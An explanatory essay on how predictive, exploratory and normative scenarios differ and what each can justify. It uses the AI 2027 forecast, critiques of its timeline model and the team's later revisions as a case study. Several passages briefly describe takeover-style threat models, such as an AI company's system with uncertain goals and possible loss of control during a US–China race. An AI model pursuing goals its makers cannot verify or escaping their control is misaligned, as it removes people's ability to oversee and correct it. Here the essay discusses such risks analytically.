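# What predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios can justify in AI strategy

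## What are predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios?

A scenario describes a possible future, the path that leads to it, or both. American military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s. Oil companies, environmental agencies and governments took up the practice, and people who plan for advanced artificial intelligence now use it too. Researchers distinguish three types by their purpose. Predictive scenarios are meant to describe what will happen, exploratory (or explorative) scenarios describe what could happen, and normative scenarios start from a goal and describe how to reach it.

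"Scenario" has no settled definition. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the scholarly literature for sentences that begin "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", kept 77 definitions and counted the words in them. "Future" came up 85 times, "possible" 26 times and "plausible" 19 times. Neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the 26 most common terms. They conclude that a scenario is a plausible story about a future shaped by outside forces, and that it is one of a set of different stories. However, most of their texts come from one school, whose members build scenarios in group discussion instead of by computer simulation, so the finding fits exploratory scenarios better than the other kinds.

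Sources disagree on whether a prediction counts as a scenario. EFRAG, the body that drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, defines scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses "forecasting" to cover expert surveys, prediction markets, models of computing power and trend extrapolation, and treats scenario planning as a complement to these. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) counts predictions as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way. With this broad use, a reader cannot tell from the word "scenario" alone whether the author is predicting anything.

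### Three questions and six types

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenarios by what the user wants to know, and divide each of the three kinds into two. *The Field of Scenarios*, a working paper by Goeminne and Mutombo for a Belgian research project, lists the six resulting questions.

| Kind | Type | Question | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | Economic conditions over a company's planning period |
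| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if certain specified events occur? | The effects of a new farm policy |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside our control? | Climate futures that depend on how much greenhouse gas the sea absorbs |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | The range of effects that one policy could have |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | The most efficient mix of measures for an emissions limit |
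| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the present structure blocks the way? | An energy system without fossil fuels |

A forecast describes what will happen if the most likely development unfolds. That condition adds almost nothing, since the forecaster also believes it will be met. A what-if scenario describes what will follow depending on whether a particular event happens, such as a change of policy. Its author doesn't have to think either outcome is more likely.

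The two exploratory types differ in whether they include what the planner controls. External scenarios leave out the planner's own measures, so that the planner can later test policies against the scenarios. Strategic scenarios include those measures and trace how their consequences vary with external conditions. The normative types differ in how much of the present they preserve. Transforming scenarios require a break with existing trends and typically extend 25 to 50 years ahead.

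Goeminne and Mutombo concede that the line between what-if and exploratory scenarios is hard to draw. Exploratory scenarios usually have a longer horizon, and the futures in a set differ in structure, not just in degree. A sharper test for weighing conclusions is that a what-if scenario is used to claim that an outcome will follow from an event, whereas an exploratory scenario is used to claim only that it may.

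Börjeson and colleagues review nine earlier typologies, several of which rest on an older division into probable, possible and preferable futures. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) instead sorts by technique, into eight categories with 23 variations. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van ’t Klooster and de Wit, 2019), a guide for Dutch policymakers, has no predictive category and describes only two kinds of scenario, one about how the world may change and one about what policymakers may want to achieve.

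A list of techniques helps someone build a scenario, but it is a poor guide to what follows from one, because experts who answer a questionnaire may be estimating a date, imagining dangers or setting a goal. The three questions are more helpful because each limits what can count as an answer. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 papers, 21 of them mainly about AI, uses these questions to introduce the scenario method. It identifies five purposes for which computing researchers use scenarios, including gathering stakeholders' needs and anticipating threats. None of the five is to estimate how likely a future is.

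One study can combine several kinds of scenario. Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids, and describe a common pattern in which participants explore a broad range of futures, then agree on a goal and build paths towards it. The conclusions of each part need their own support. Exploring possible futures does not justify the choice of goal, and agreeing on a goal is not evidence that it will be reached.

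### Where the three kinds came from

The three-way division is older than the typology. In the mid-1960s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences convened a Commission on the Year 2000, whose discussions were published in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). One participant, the oceanographer Roger Revelle, took carbon dioxide as an example. Its concentration in the air was rising by about a quarter of a percent a year, and on that trend the air of 2000 would hold about 25 percent more of it than the air of 1900. The effect on the climate depended on causal relations that nobody yet understood well, so the temperature might rise by a few tenths of a degree, or by three or four degrees. If people wanted the climate to stay as it was, they would have to invent countermeasures. The projected trend is predictive, the range of possible temperatures is exploratory, and the goal of an unchanged climate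 is normative.

Forecasting has the longest history of the three. Andersson (2012) traces the forecasting of the 1960s to economic planning between the world wars and, before that, to national accounting. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* describes forecasting as the leading concept in the study of the future from the 1940s to the 1970s. In 1967 the systems theorist Erich Jantsch defined a forecast as a probabilistic statement about the future, made with fairly high confidence. By then some practitioners had grown wary, including the sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the Commission and complained that most forecasting merely extrapolated time series. He wanted several "alternative futures", partly because any single projection may be wrong and partly because people who dwell on one picture may overlook better paths.

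Exploratory scenarios get their name from Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, the research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* recounts that Kahn used scenarios to think through the use of hydrogen bombs. The word came from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, turned from military strategy to the long-term future in the mid-1960s. Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" and would not have used the word for a prediction.

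They still made predictions. Their essay in *Toward the Year 2000* lists one hundred technical innovations that they thought likely by the end of the century and gives a "surprise-free" projection of current trends. Kahn also mixed kinds of scenario within a single text. In *The First Task*, Kahn, Brown and Martel offer an image of a desirable future that they say should raise morale, and add that its real virtue is that it may prove accurate as a forecast.

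Pierre Wack and colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into business and gave them the form most planners now know, a small set of contrasting, plausible stories. Shell made it a rule to test every significant investment proposal against different scenarios.

Normative scenarios have several origins. The French school of *la prospective* began in the 1950s with the idea of the future as a project. Jantsch later separated normative from exploratory forecasting and gave the Apollo space programme as an example of normative forecasting. The best-known method came from the Canadian energy researcher John Robinson, who coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited earlier work by Amory Lovins on energy systems without large power stations. Robinson asked how to reach a desirable future, however unlikely, by working back from it to the measures it would require.

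### Possible, plausible, probable and preferable

In the scenario literature, a future is possible if nothing rules it out. The French futurists Michel Godet and Fabrice Roubelat distinguish all the futures people can imagine from the smaller group of "realizable" futures that remain after accounting for constraints. Some desirable futures are not realizable.

People judge a story plausible when they find it coherent and think it could happen. That judgement depends on what they already know and expect, so what seems plausible can differ from what is possible. Novelists described cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed, and a careful planner of the time might well have rejected those stories as implausible.

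A plausible story can be improbable. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before. Each step is plausible, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. With ten such steps, it is about 11 percent. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of a standard textbook on forecasting, says that other forecasts from expert judgement aim at a likely outcome, but any one scenario may have a low probability. Kahn and Wiener called their projection surprise-free because it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility, but Kahn remarked that the biggest surprise of all would be for it to come true. Even the most likely of twenty possible futures will probably not happen if it has only a 10 percent chance.

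Whether a future is preferable depends on a person's values, so two people who agree on every fact may rank the same futures in opposite order.

### Four sorts of conclusion

Scenario studies end in four kinds of conclusion: that something can happen, that it is likely, that it would happen if a stated condition were met, or that somebody ought to do something.

An author can show that something could happen by describing one coherent path to it that no known constraint blocks. To show that it is likely, the author also needs a reason to favour that path over the alternatives, such as a trend whose causes are understood or a method with a good record. A conditional claim, that Y will happen if X does, requires evidence that Y follows from X, but not that X will happen. An engineer can show that a dam would fail in a flood of a certain height without knowing when such a flood will come. Adding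 a probability for X turns the conditional claim into one about likelihood. If X has a 30 percent chance and Y follows from X nine times in ten, the chance of Y is at least 27 percent. A conclusion about what somebody ought to do also requires a value judgement that some goal is worth what people must give up to reach it.

The automation of AI research makes a good test case because people write predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios about it. The dates and figures below are invented.

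A forecaster might write: "The tasks that AI systems can complete alone have grown longer at a steady pace for several years, and will continue to. By the end of 2029, AI systems will design and run most of the experiments at the leading AI companies." This is a claim about what is likely. To make it a what-if claim, the forecaster would drop the date and write that if AI systems come to run most experiments, the time between model generations will halve. Someone who expects no such automation could consistently accept that claim.

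An exploratory study would present contrasting stories. In one, AI systems run the experiments but computing power is scarce, so progress speeds up only a little and several companies stay level. In another, each generation of systems speeds up the next, one company pulls a year ahead, and its government takes control of the work. If the stories are sound, they show only that both futures are possible. They don't show which is more likely, or whether together they cover most of what might happen.

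A normative scenario would start from a target future and work back to the steps needed to reach it. For example, "In 2040, AI systems do most AI research, and inspectors outside the companies can examine any project and halt it. For this to happen, inspectors must have secure access to the companies' records by 2035, and by 2030 the law must require companies to keep those records." At best, the author has shown one way to reach that future. Whether legislators should pass the law depends on whether they want that future, whether the steps would bring it about, and whether a less burdensome route exists.

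Different things would count against each text. If people still run most experiments at the end of 2029, the forecast was wrong. The what-if claim remains untested unless its condition occurs. The exploratory pair is not refuted if neither story comes true, since its author never said that either would. A critic would have to show that one of the stories is incoherent or conflicts with a constraint. Readers can object to the normative scenario if they doubt that its steps lead to the goal or if they do not share the goal.

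Readers can therefore check which of the four conclusions a published study presents and which its method supports. These do not always match, and people who later use the study can draw further conclusions that the method does not support. Dammers and colleagues describe two Dutch cases that started from the same well-made set of exploratory scenarios, which could support conclusions about what can happen. Most cost-benefit analyses of motorway extensions presented only one scenario from the set, usually the one with the fastest growth in traffic, and labelled it a middle course or a prognosis, so that a possible future was treated as a probable one. The planners who drew up a long-term strategy for the Randstad, the urban west of the Netherlands, used only the two scenarios with high economic growth, because they saw growth as a goal as well as a possibility. When the economic crisis came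 in 2008, it was unclear which of the planned investments would still pay off in a low-growth economy.

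## When does a predictive scenario justify a belief about what will happen?

A predictive scenario justifies a belief about the future only as far as its author has good reason to think the outcome likely. In a long scenario, the author usually has good reason to believe some claims but not others, so readers have to judge each claim separately. The best-known AI scenario of recent years, a 2025 account of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027, is a good case to study because its writers published the model behind their dates, graded their early predictions and revised their forecasts at least four times by November 2026.

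### Why a whole story is less likely than its parts

A scenario with ten steps, each 90 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only about a 35 percent chance of coming true, because the probabilities multiply. Someone who finds every step convincing should still think the scenario as a whole probably won't happen.

No story can be more likely than its least likely part. Adding a detail to a story lowers its probability unless that detail was certain to follow anyway, but psychologists have found that extra detail can make a story seem more likely.

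The 90 percent in this example is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have happened. Critics sometimes multiply the chance of each step on its own instead, which can make a story look far less likely than it is. Suppose ten events each have a 50 percent chance, and all of them happen if a single cause occurs, such as the full automation of programming, and none happen otherwise. The chance that all ten happen is then 50 percent, but multiplying their separate chances gives about 0.1 percent.

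An outcome can also be more likely than any one story that leads to it. In the ten-step example, the last step has at least a 35 percent chance, and more if other paths lead there too. A reader who doubts the story because of step four may therefore have little reason to doubt its ending.

A detailed forecast can support belief in each of its main claims separately, based on the evidence for that claim. The detail also lets other people score the forecaster. They can check whether an AI system scored 85 percent on a named test by the middle of a named year, whereas "AI will change the economy" is too vague to be shown wrong. Once a forecaster has made many such checkable claims, readers can count how many came true and decide how far to trust the next forecast on similar questions.

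### The most likely year and the median year

Forecasts of when something will happen often spread probability over several years. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
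| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 16% | 39% |
| 2029 | 12% | 51% |
| Later, or never | 49% | |

If no later year has a chance above 18 percent, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029. Forecasts for new technologies often have a median later than the most likely year, because a technology cannot arrive before today but may take decades. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly set a story in 2027 while giving a 77 percent chance that the technology will not have arrived by the end of that year. A 23 percent chance of something dangerous may be ample reason to prepare for it, but it does not justify believing that it will happen.

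A related error can arise when an author writes a story forwards and picks the most likely next step each time, which can make the story end too early. Suppose a technology has two stages of development left, and each stage has a 40 percent chance of taking one year, a 30 percent chance of taking two and a 30 percent chance of taking three. The most likely length of each stage is one year, so the story ends after two years, but the chance of that is only 0.4 times 0.4, or 16 percent. A total of four years is about twice as likely, at 33 percent, because three combinations of stage lengths add up to it.

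### A scenario set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write it, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text in a livelier style. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, summarizes the plot. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, leading by early 2028 to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries cut corners on safety in an arms race.

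*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, with the goal of "predictive accuracy", and "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges’ response to AI 2027*, the writers deny attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events described will not happen. The same group later put its recommendations into a separate scenario, *AI 2040*.

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending. The team then discarded the draft and repeated the process. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the team wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that followed events all the way through.

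AI 2027 has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That wish is not evidence that the hopeful ending is likely. Since the two endings cannot both come true, readers would need a probability for each to treat them as a forecast. Without those probabilities, the pair supports only the claim that either could happen, which is the kind of conclusion an exploratory study reaches.

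In November 2025 the team added a note clarifying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had written much the same at the launch. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept the story in 2027 because he still considered 2027 the most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events in it move faster than in about four out of five of the futures they expected.

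So even readers who trusted the forecasters completely had no reason in April 2025 to believe that AGI would arrive in 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, went further, arguing that each passage describes something less likely than the one before. Adding events to a story does make the whole story less likely, but that is true of every detailed forecast, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures. Marcus's other complaint, that the piece contains no serious analysis of alternatives, matters more, because calling an outcome likely means comparing it with other outcomes, and readers can't do that with a single story.

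### Criticism of the model behind the date

The scenario's supplements included a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is, roughly, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, many times faster and in many copies. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) is the strongest published criticism. In it, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code line by line.

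One version of the model relies on a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes with 80 percent reliability. The modellers started from a horizon of 15 minutes and projected it forwards until it reached the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put that level at ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic, another modeller, put it at a month and a half.

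The AI 2027 timelines forecast gave about 40 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take 45 months in total (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the horizon passes any threshold in under four years, wherever it starts. titotal reports that a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

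titotal found few arguments for that particular curve, and thought that one of them pointed the other way. Public data could not settle the matter either, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the data about equally well. On one the horizon becomes infinite by 2030, and on the other it reaches only a few months by then. The critique goes on to draw six curves, each with a plausible justification. The earliest reaches a superhuman coder in about a year and the last never does.

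The critique also describes mismatches between the published account and the code. As published, the modellers' preferred method fits a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that the team shared publicly as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments. They accepted several of these points, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that a forecast of AGI has to include factors for which nobody has data, that forecasters should use judgement to adjust such estimates,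 and that their model was the least bad one available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two sides in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* and thought that titotal in places demanded too close a fit to past data.

titotal is right about what kind of evidence the model provides. A model with many parameters set by judgement mostly records its makers' judgement, and Lifland agreed in the discussion that many of the parameters had little empirical support. Readers who took the graphs for an extrapolation of measured trends overrated them. The reply is also right that a "serious possibility" needs much less support than a date does. Three of titotal's six curves reach Jurkovic's threshold by mid-2027. titotal endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely, but if the data are consistent with such different futures, they do not rule out the early ones.

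### Grading the early predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) scores the team's own scenario by comparing how fast each measured quantity moved in 2025 with the pace the scenario predicted. A score of 50 percent means that the quantity moved half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A note added later gives a preliminary figure of about 75 percent for July 2026.

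The results varied a great deal between topics:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story.
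- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, though the graders were very unsure whether any company had carried out a larger training run than that of GPT-4.5.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine these results. Averaging over categories of prediction gives between 58 and 66 percent, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. For example, if one category has nine predictions exactly on pace and another has a single prediction at 20 percent, the average over all ten predictions is 92 percent, but the average of the two categories is 60 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories, which is reasonable because a topic should not count for more just because the scenario mentions it more often. But since the figure depends on this choice, there is no single pace of progress to measure.

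Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected to the 65 percent figure. The scenario depends above all on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the graders had scored progress on that item at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025, so the whole line had shifted down while its slope stayed about the same. This answers the charge that progress was only 17 percent as fast as expected, but they had still been wrong about the starting point for the quantity that mattered most.

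*Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, rated the scenario more favorably than the authors' February grades did. It put reality about one month behind the scenario and judged that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, though it noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The two assessments differ partly because a scenario can get events roughly right and numbers wrong. The post checks whether the described events happened, while the February grades measure how far quantities had moved.

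In August 2026 the team repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the change since February may come from the different set of predictions.

### Four revisions in a year

The team's forecast dates also moved, first later and then earlier. From December 2025 to August 2026 they forecast the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 they focused on a later milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

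| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median 2030 | Median mid-2032 | New model, with less speed-up from early AI help |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 | Median January 2030 | Two new forecasting methods, similar results |
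| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) presented a new model that reached full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's parameters, the difference was five years. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, the tendency of each further software improvement to take more work. It had also overestimated how much partly capable AI systems would help, in part because of a bug. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

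These improvements to the model changed the team's views more than new evidence did. A forecast that shifts by several years when its makers correct their own reasoning was less certain than its published spread suggested. Lifland had partly allowed for this, suspecting that the old model had undiscovered flaws. Its forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, so Lifland set a later personal median of 2030.

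By April the medians had moved earlier again, by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to a new version of METR's measurements, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. On a simple exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that last change makes the date about six months earlier. Unlike the other three changes, which follow from measurements that anyone can check, it rests on an impression. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published two weeks later by a separate research group, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of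 four measures of AI capability.

The August update added two ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimate is May 2028.

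The result is sensitive to the first number, current uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in a survey. With the other two values unchanged, starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting at 4 gives autumn 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. The three co-authors also differed widely in how sure they were. Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070.

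Some members of the team had been estimating what would happen in the world, while others had assumed that nobody would slow AI development down. In August they also decided that their forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This made the forecasts conditional, so someone who expects governments to halt AI development next year can accept all the new dates and still believe that none of the milestones will be reached by those dates.

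The sharpest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

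Their main reason was a new report by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current extra speed came from AI itself. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The forecasters reckoned this was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. In the most aggressive version of their own model three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent.

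A model that gives a probability under 4 percent to something that then seems to happen is probably wrong somewhere. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusions. The evidence for the speed-up also has weak points. METR called the 80 percent share attributed to AI a guess, and if AI accounts for only 40 percent of the extra speed, its contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.4. The public version of METR's report omits the evidence that growth in computing power cannot explain the acceleration. The estimated increase also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. The November forecast justifies taking 2027 much more seriously than readers had reason to in the spring, but it does not justify planning on that year alone.

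These changes are smaller than earlier ones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median for AGI as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It also corrects newspapers that compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was.

### What early success shows about the later story

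In the scenario, trends already under way in April 2025 continue until early 2027, with AI agents improving, revenue growing and companies building larger data centres. After that, AI systems speed up their own development until they surpass people at almost everything, and governments react to a situation nobody has faced before. A reader at Second Thoughts objected that the first set of predictions does not imply the second.

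A good record on the first part shows that the forecasters understand near-term trends. Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with a scenario published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. However, it dated the export controls to 2024 instead of 2022, and it predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear. The scenario is good evidence of skill, but people noticed it because it had turned out well, and they have mostly forgotten the 2021 scenarios that turned out badly.

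How much we can learn from such a record about the later part of a scenario depends on what rival views predicted. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two views: that AI research will soon accelerate explosively, and that AI will progress steadily for decades. If the events of 2025 and early 2026 were 80 percent likely under the first view and 70 percent likely under the second, they raise the chance of the first view only from 50 to about 53 percent. The Second Thoughts post argued that the two camps' predictions do not differ until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that plenty of evidence would appear before then, though it would need careful interpretation, and the author changed the claim to say that the predictions do not differ *much*.

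METR's estimate is evidence of the kind Lifland meant. People who expected AI to contribute little to AI research had less reason to expect this estimate than the forecasters did, so it should move opinion further than revenue or benchmark scores can. But it bears on the start of the explosion, and the scenario also requires the speed-up to produce further speed-ups. That depends on how quickly AI systems improve as researchers and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If each doubling of research speed takes 70 percent as long as the one before, as in the 2025 model, many doublings happen within a short time, but if each takes 20 percent longer, growth slows down. In the median case of the team's December 2025 model, improvements in the AI systems' research judgement alone produced slowing growth, and only 38 percent of the simulations had doublings that came faster and faster. Growth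 in computing power could still speed up progress.

The scenario's political predictions have the weakest record so far. In its section on mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* rates that section "more of a miss", since no consolidation seemed to have happened, and describes public attention to AI as the scenario's largest error among the quantities the update measured. The section came closer on technology, putting Chinese models six months behind American ones when the gap was about four. Later chapters depend on how two governments behave in an arms race over superhuman AI, and the scenario's writers liken their whole task to predicting the course of a third world war. Their record on data centres and revenue gives little reason to trust them on how governments will behave, so belief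 in those chapters has to rest on the arguments for each step.

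## What follows from a set of exploratory scenarios?

Nobody has a good record of predicting how governments would react to superhuman AI. A planner can still describe several possible reactions and ask how a policy would fare in each. One sound scenario is enough to show that a policy can fail, but a policy that works in every scenario considered could still fail, because the future may match none of them.

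### Showing that something can happen

Gregor Betz's *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016) treats scenarios as claims about what is possible and lists a dozen mistakes that people make with them. A future is possible if it is consistent with what we know now. Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) distinguishes futures that analysts have verified, by showing that they are consistent with current knowledge, from futures that current knowledge rules out. Analysts have neither verified nor ruled out many other futures, and there are some that nobody has thought of. A sound scenario verifies one future and does not change the status of the others.

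A future left out of a set of scenarios may still be possible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) based its range for future sea levels on climate simulations alone, although scientists knew that the models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. A rise above that range was possible, but the models could not produce one. Similarly, if no scenario in an AI set includes a company losing control of its systems, that omission is not evidence about the risk.

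Ruling out a future is also difficult. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists considered whether it could create black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group argued that no consistent theory allowed stable black holes of that kind. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but points out that the argument covers only the theories that people had formulated.

It is harder to show that a scenario is possible. Many scenarios come from computer models, and every such model contains simplifications that its makers know to be false. A traffic model that lets cars drive through each other can produce a rush hour without jams, but this doesn't show that such a rush hour is possible. Betz concludes that climate, energy and economic models seem unsuited to establishing the possible consequences of policies. One solution is to show that the false assumption doesn't affect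 the result in question. For example, the traffic model might still give the right number of cars entering the city.

The same test applies to written stories, which may combine assumptions that are each reasonable but cannot all hold. Two rival AI companies could perhaps each double their computing power in a year, but factories may not make enough chips for both to do so. Writers therefore have to show that the whole story, not just each step, is consistent with what we know.

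The test is easy to pass, however, when we know very little. For example, almost any statement about AI systems in 2045 is consistent with current knowledge. Learning that an outcome "cannot be ruled out" is informative only if some evidence could have ruled it out, or if people were planning on the assumption that it would not happen.

Betz also warns against confusing what may happen with what somebody can bring about. Our galaxy may have an even number of sun-like stars, but nobody can arrange that. In 2011 WWF published a scenario in which the world runs on renewable energy by 2050, and called the goal achievable. The scenario showed at most that the goal was consistent with current knowledge, given many favourable circumstances that no government controls.

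### Testing a policy against a set

Scenario sets are mainly useful for stress-testing policies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers policymakers its five scenarios for this purpose. Each test result is a claim about how a policy would work if a scenario came true, so the tester needs evidence about the policy's effects in that future as well as the scenario itself.

With that evidence, one failure refutes the claim that a policy always works. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses the *AI 2027* scenario to test a law that would make AI companies liable for harm. The leading American company has a system that makes its research fifty times faster, but does not know whether the system shares its makers' goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it gives up its lead.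 A liability law might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it would not resolve this dilemma.

If the scenario is sound, liability is not enough on its own. AI Futures Project accepts that liability could still solve part of the problem, and that someone who worries mainly about people misusing AI may find a different future more plausible.

It is easy to find a scenario in which a policy succeeds, because the author chooses the circumstances. The AI Futures Project treats one plausible success as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. It also suggests that people whose policy makes only a small difference should ask how much they had to distort the scenario to make the policy matter.

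A policy that performs acceptably in every scenario of a set is robust across that set, but it may still fail in a scenario outside it. Its supporters often call it robust without qualification. Betz gives the example of Germany's federal regulator, which based its planning for the electricity grid on four scenarios, two of them extreme, and assumed that these covered the whole range of probable developments.

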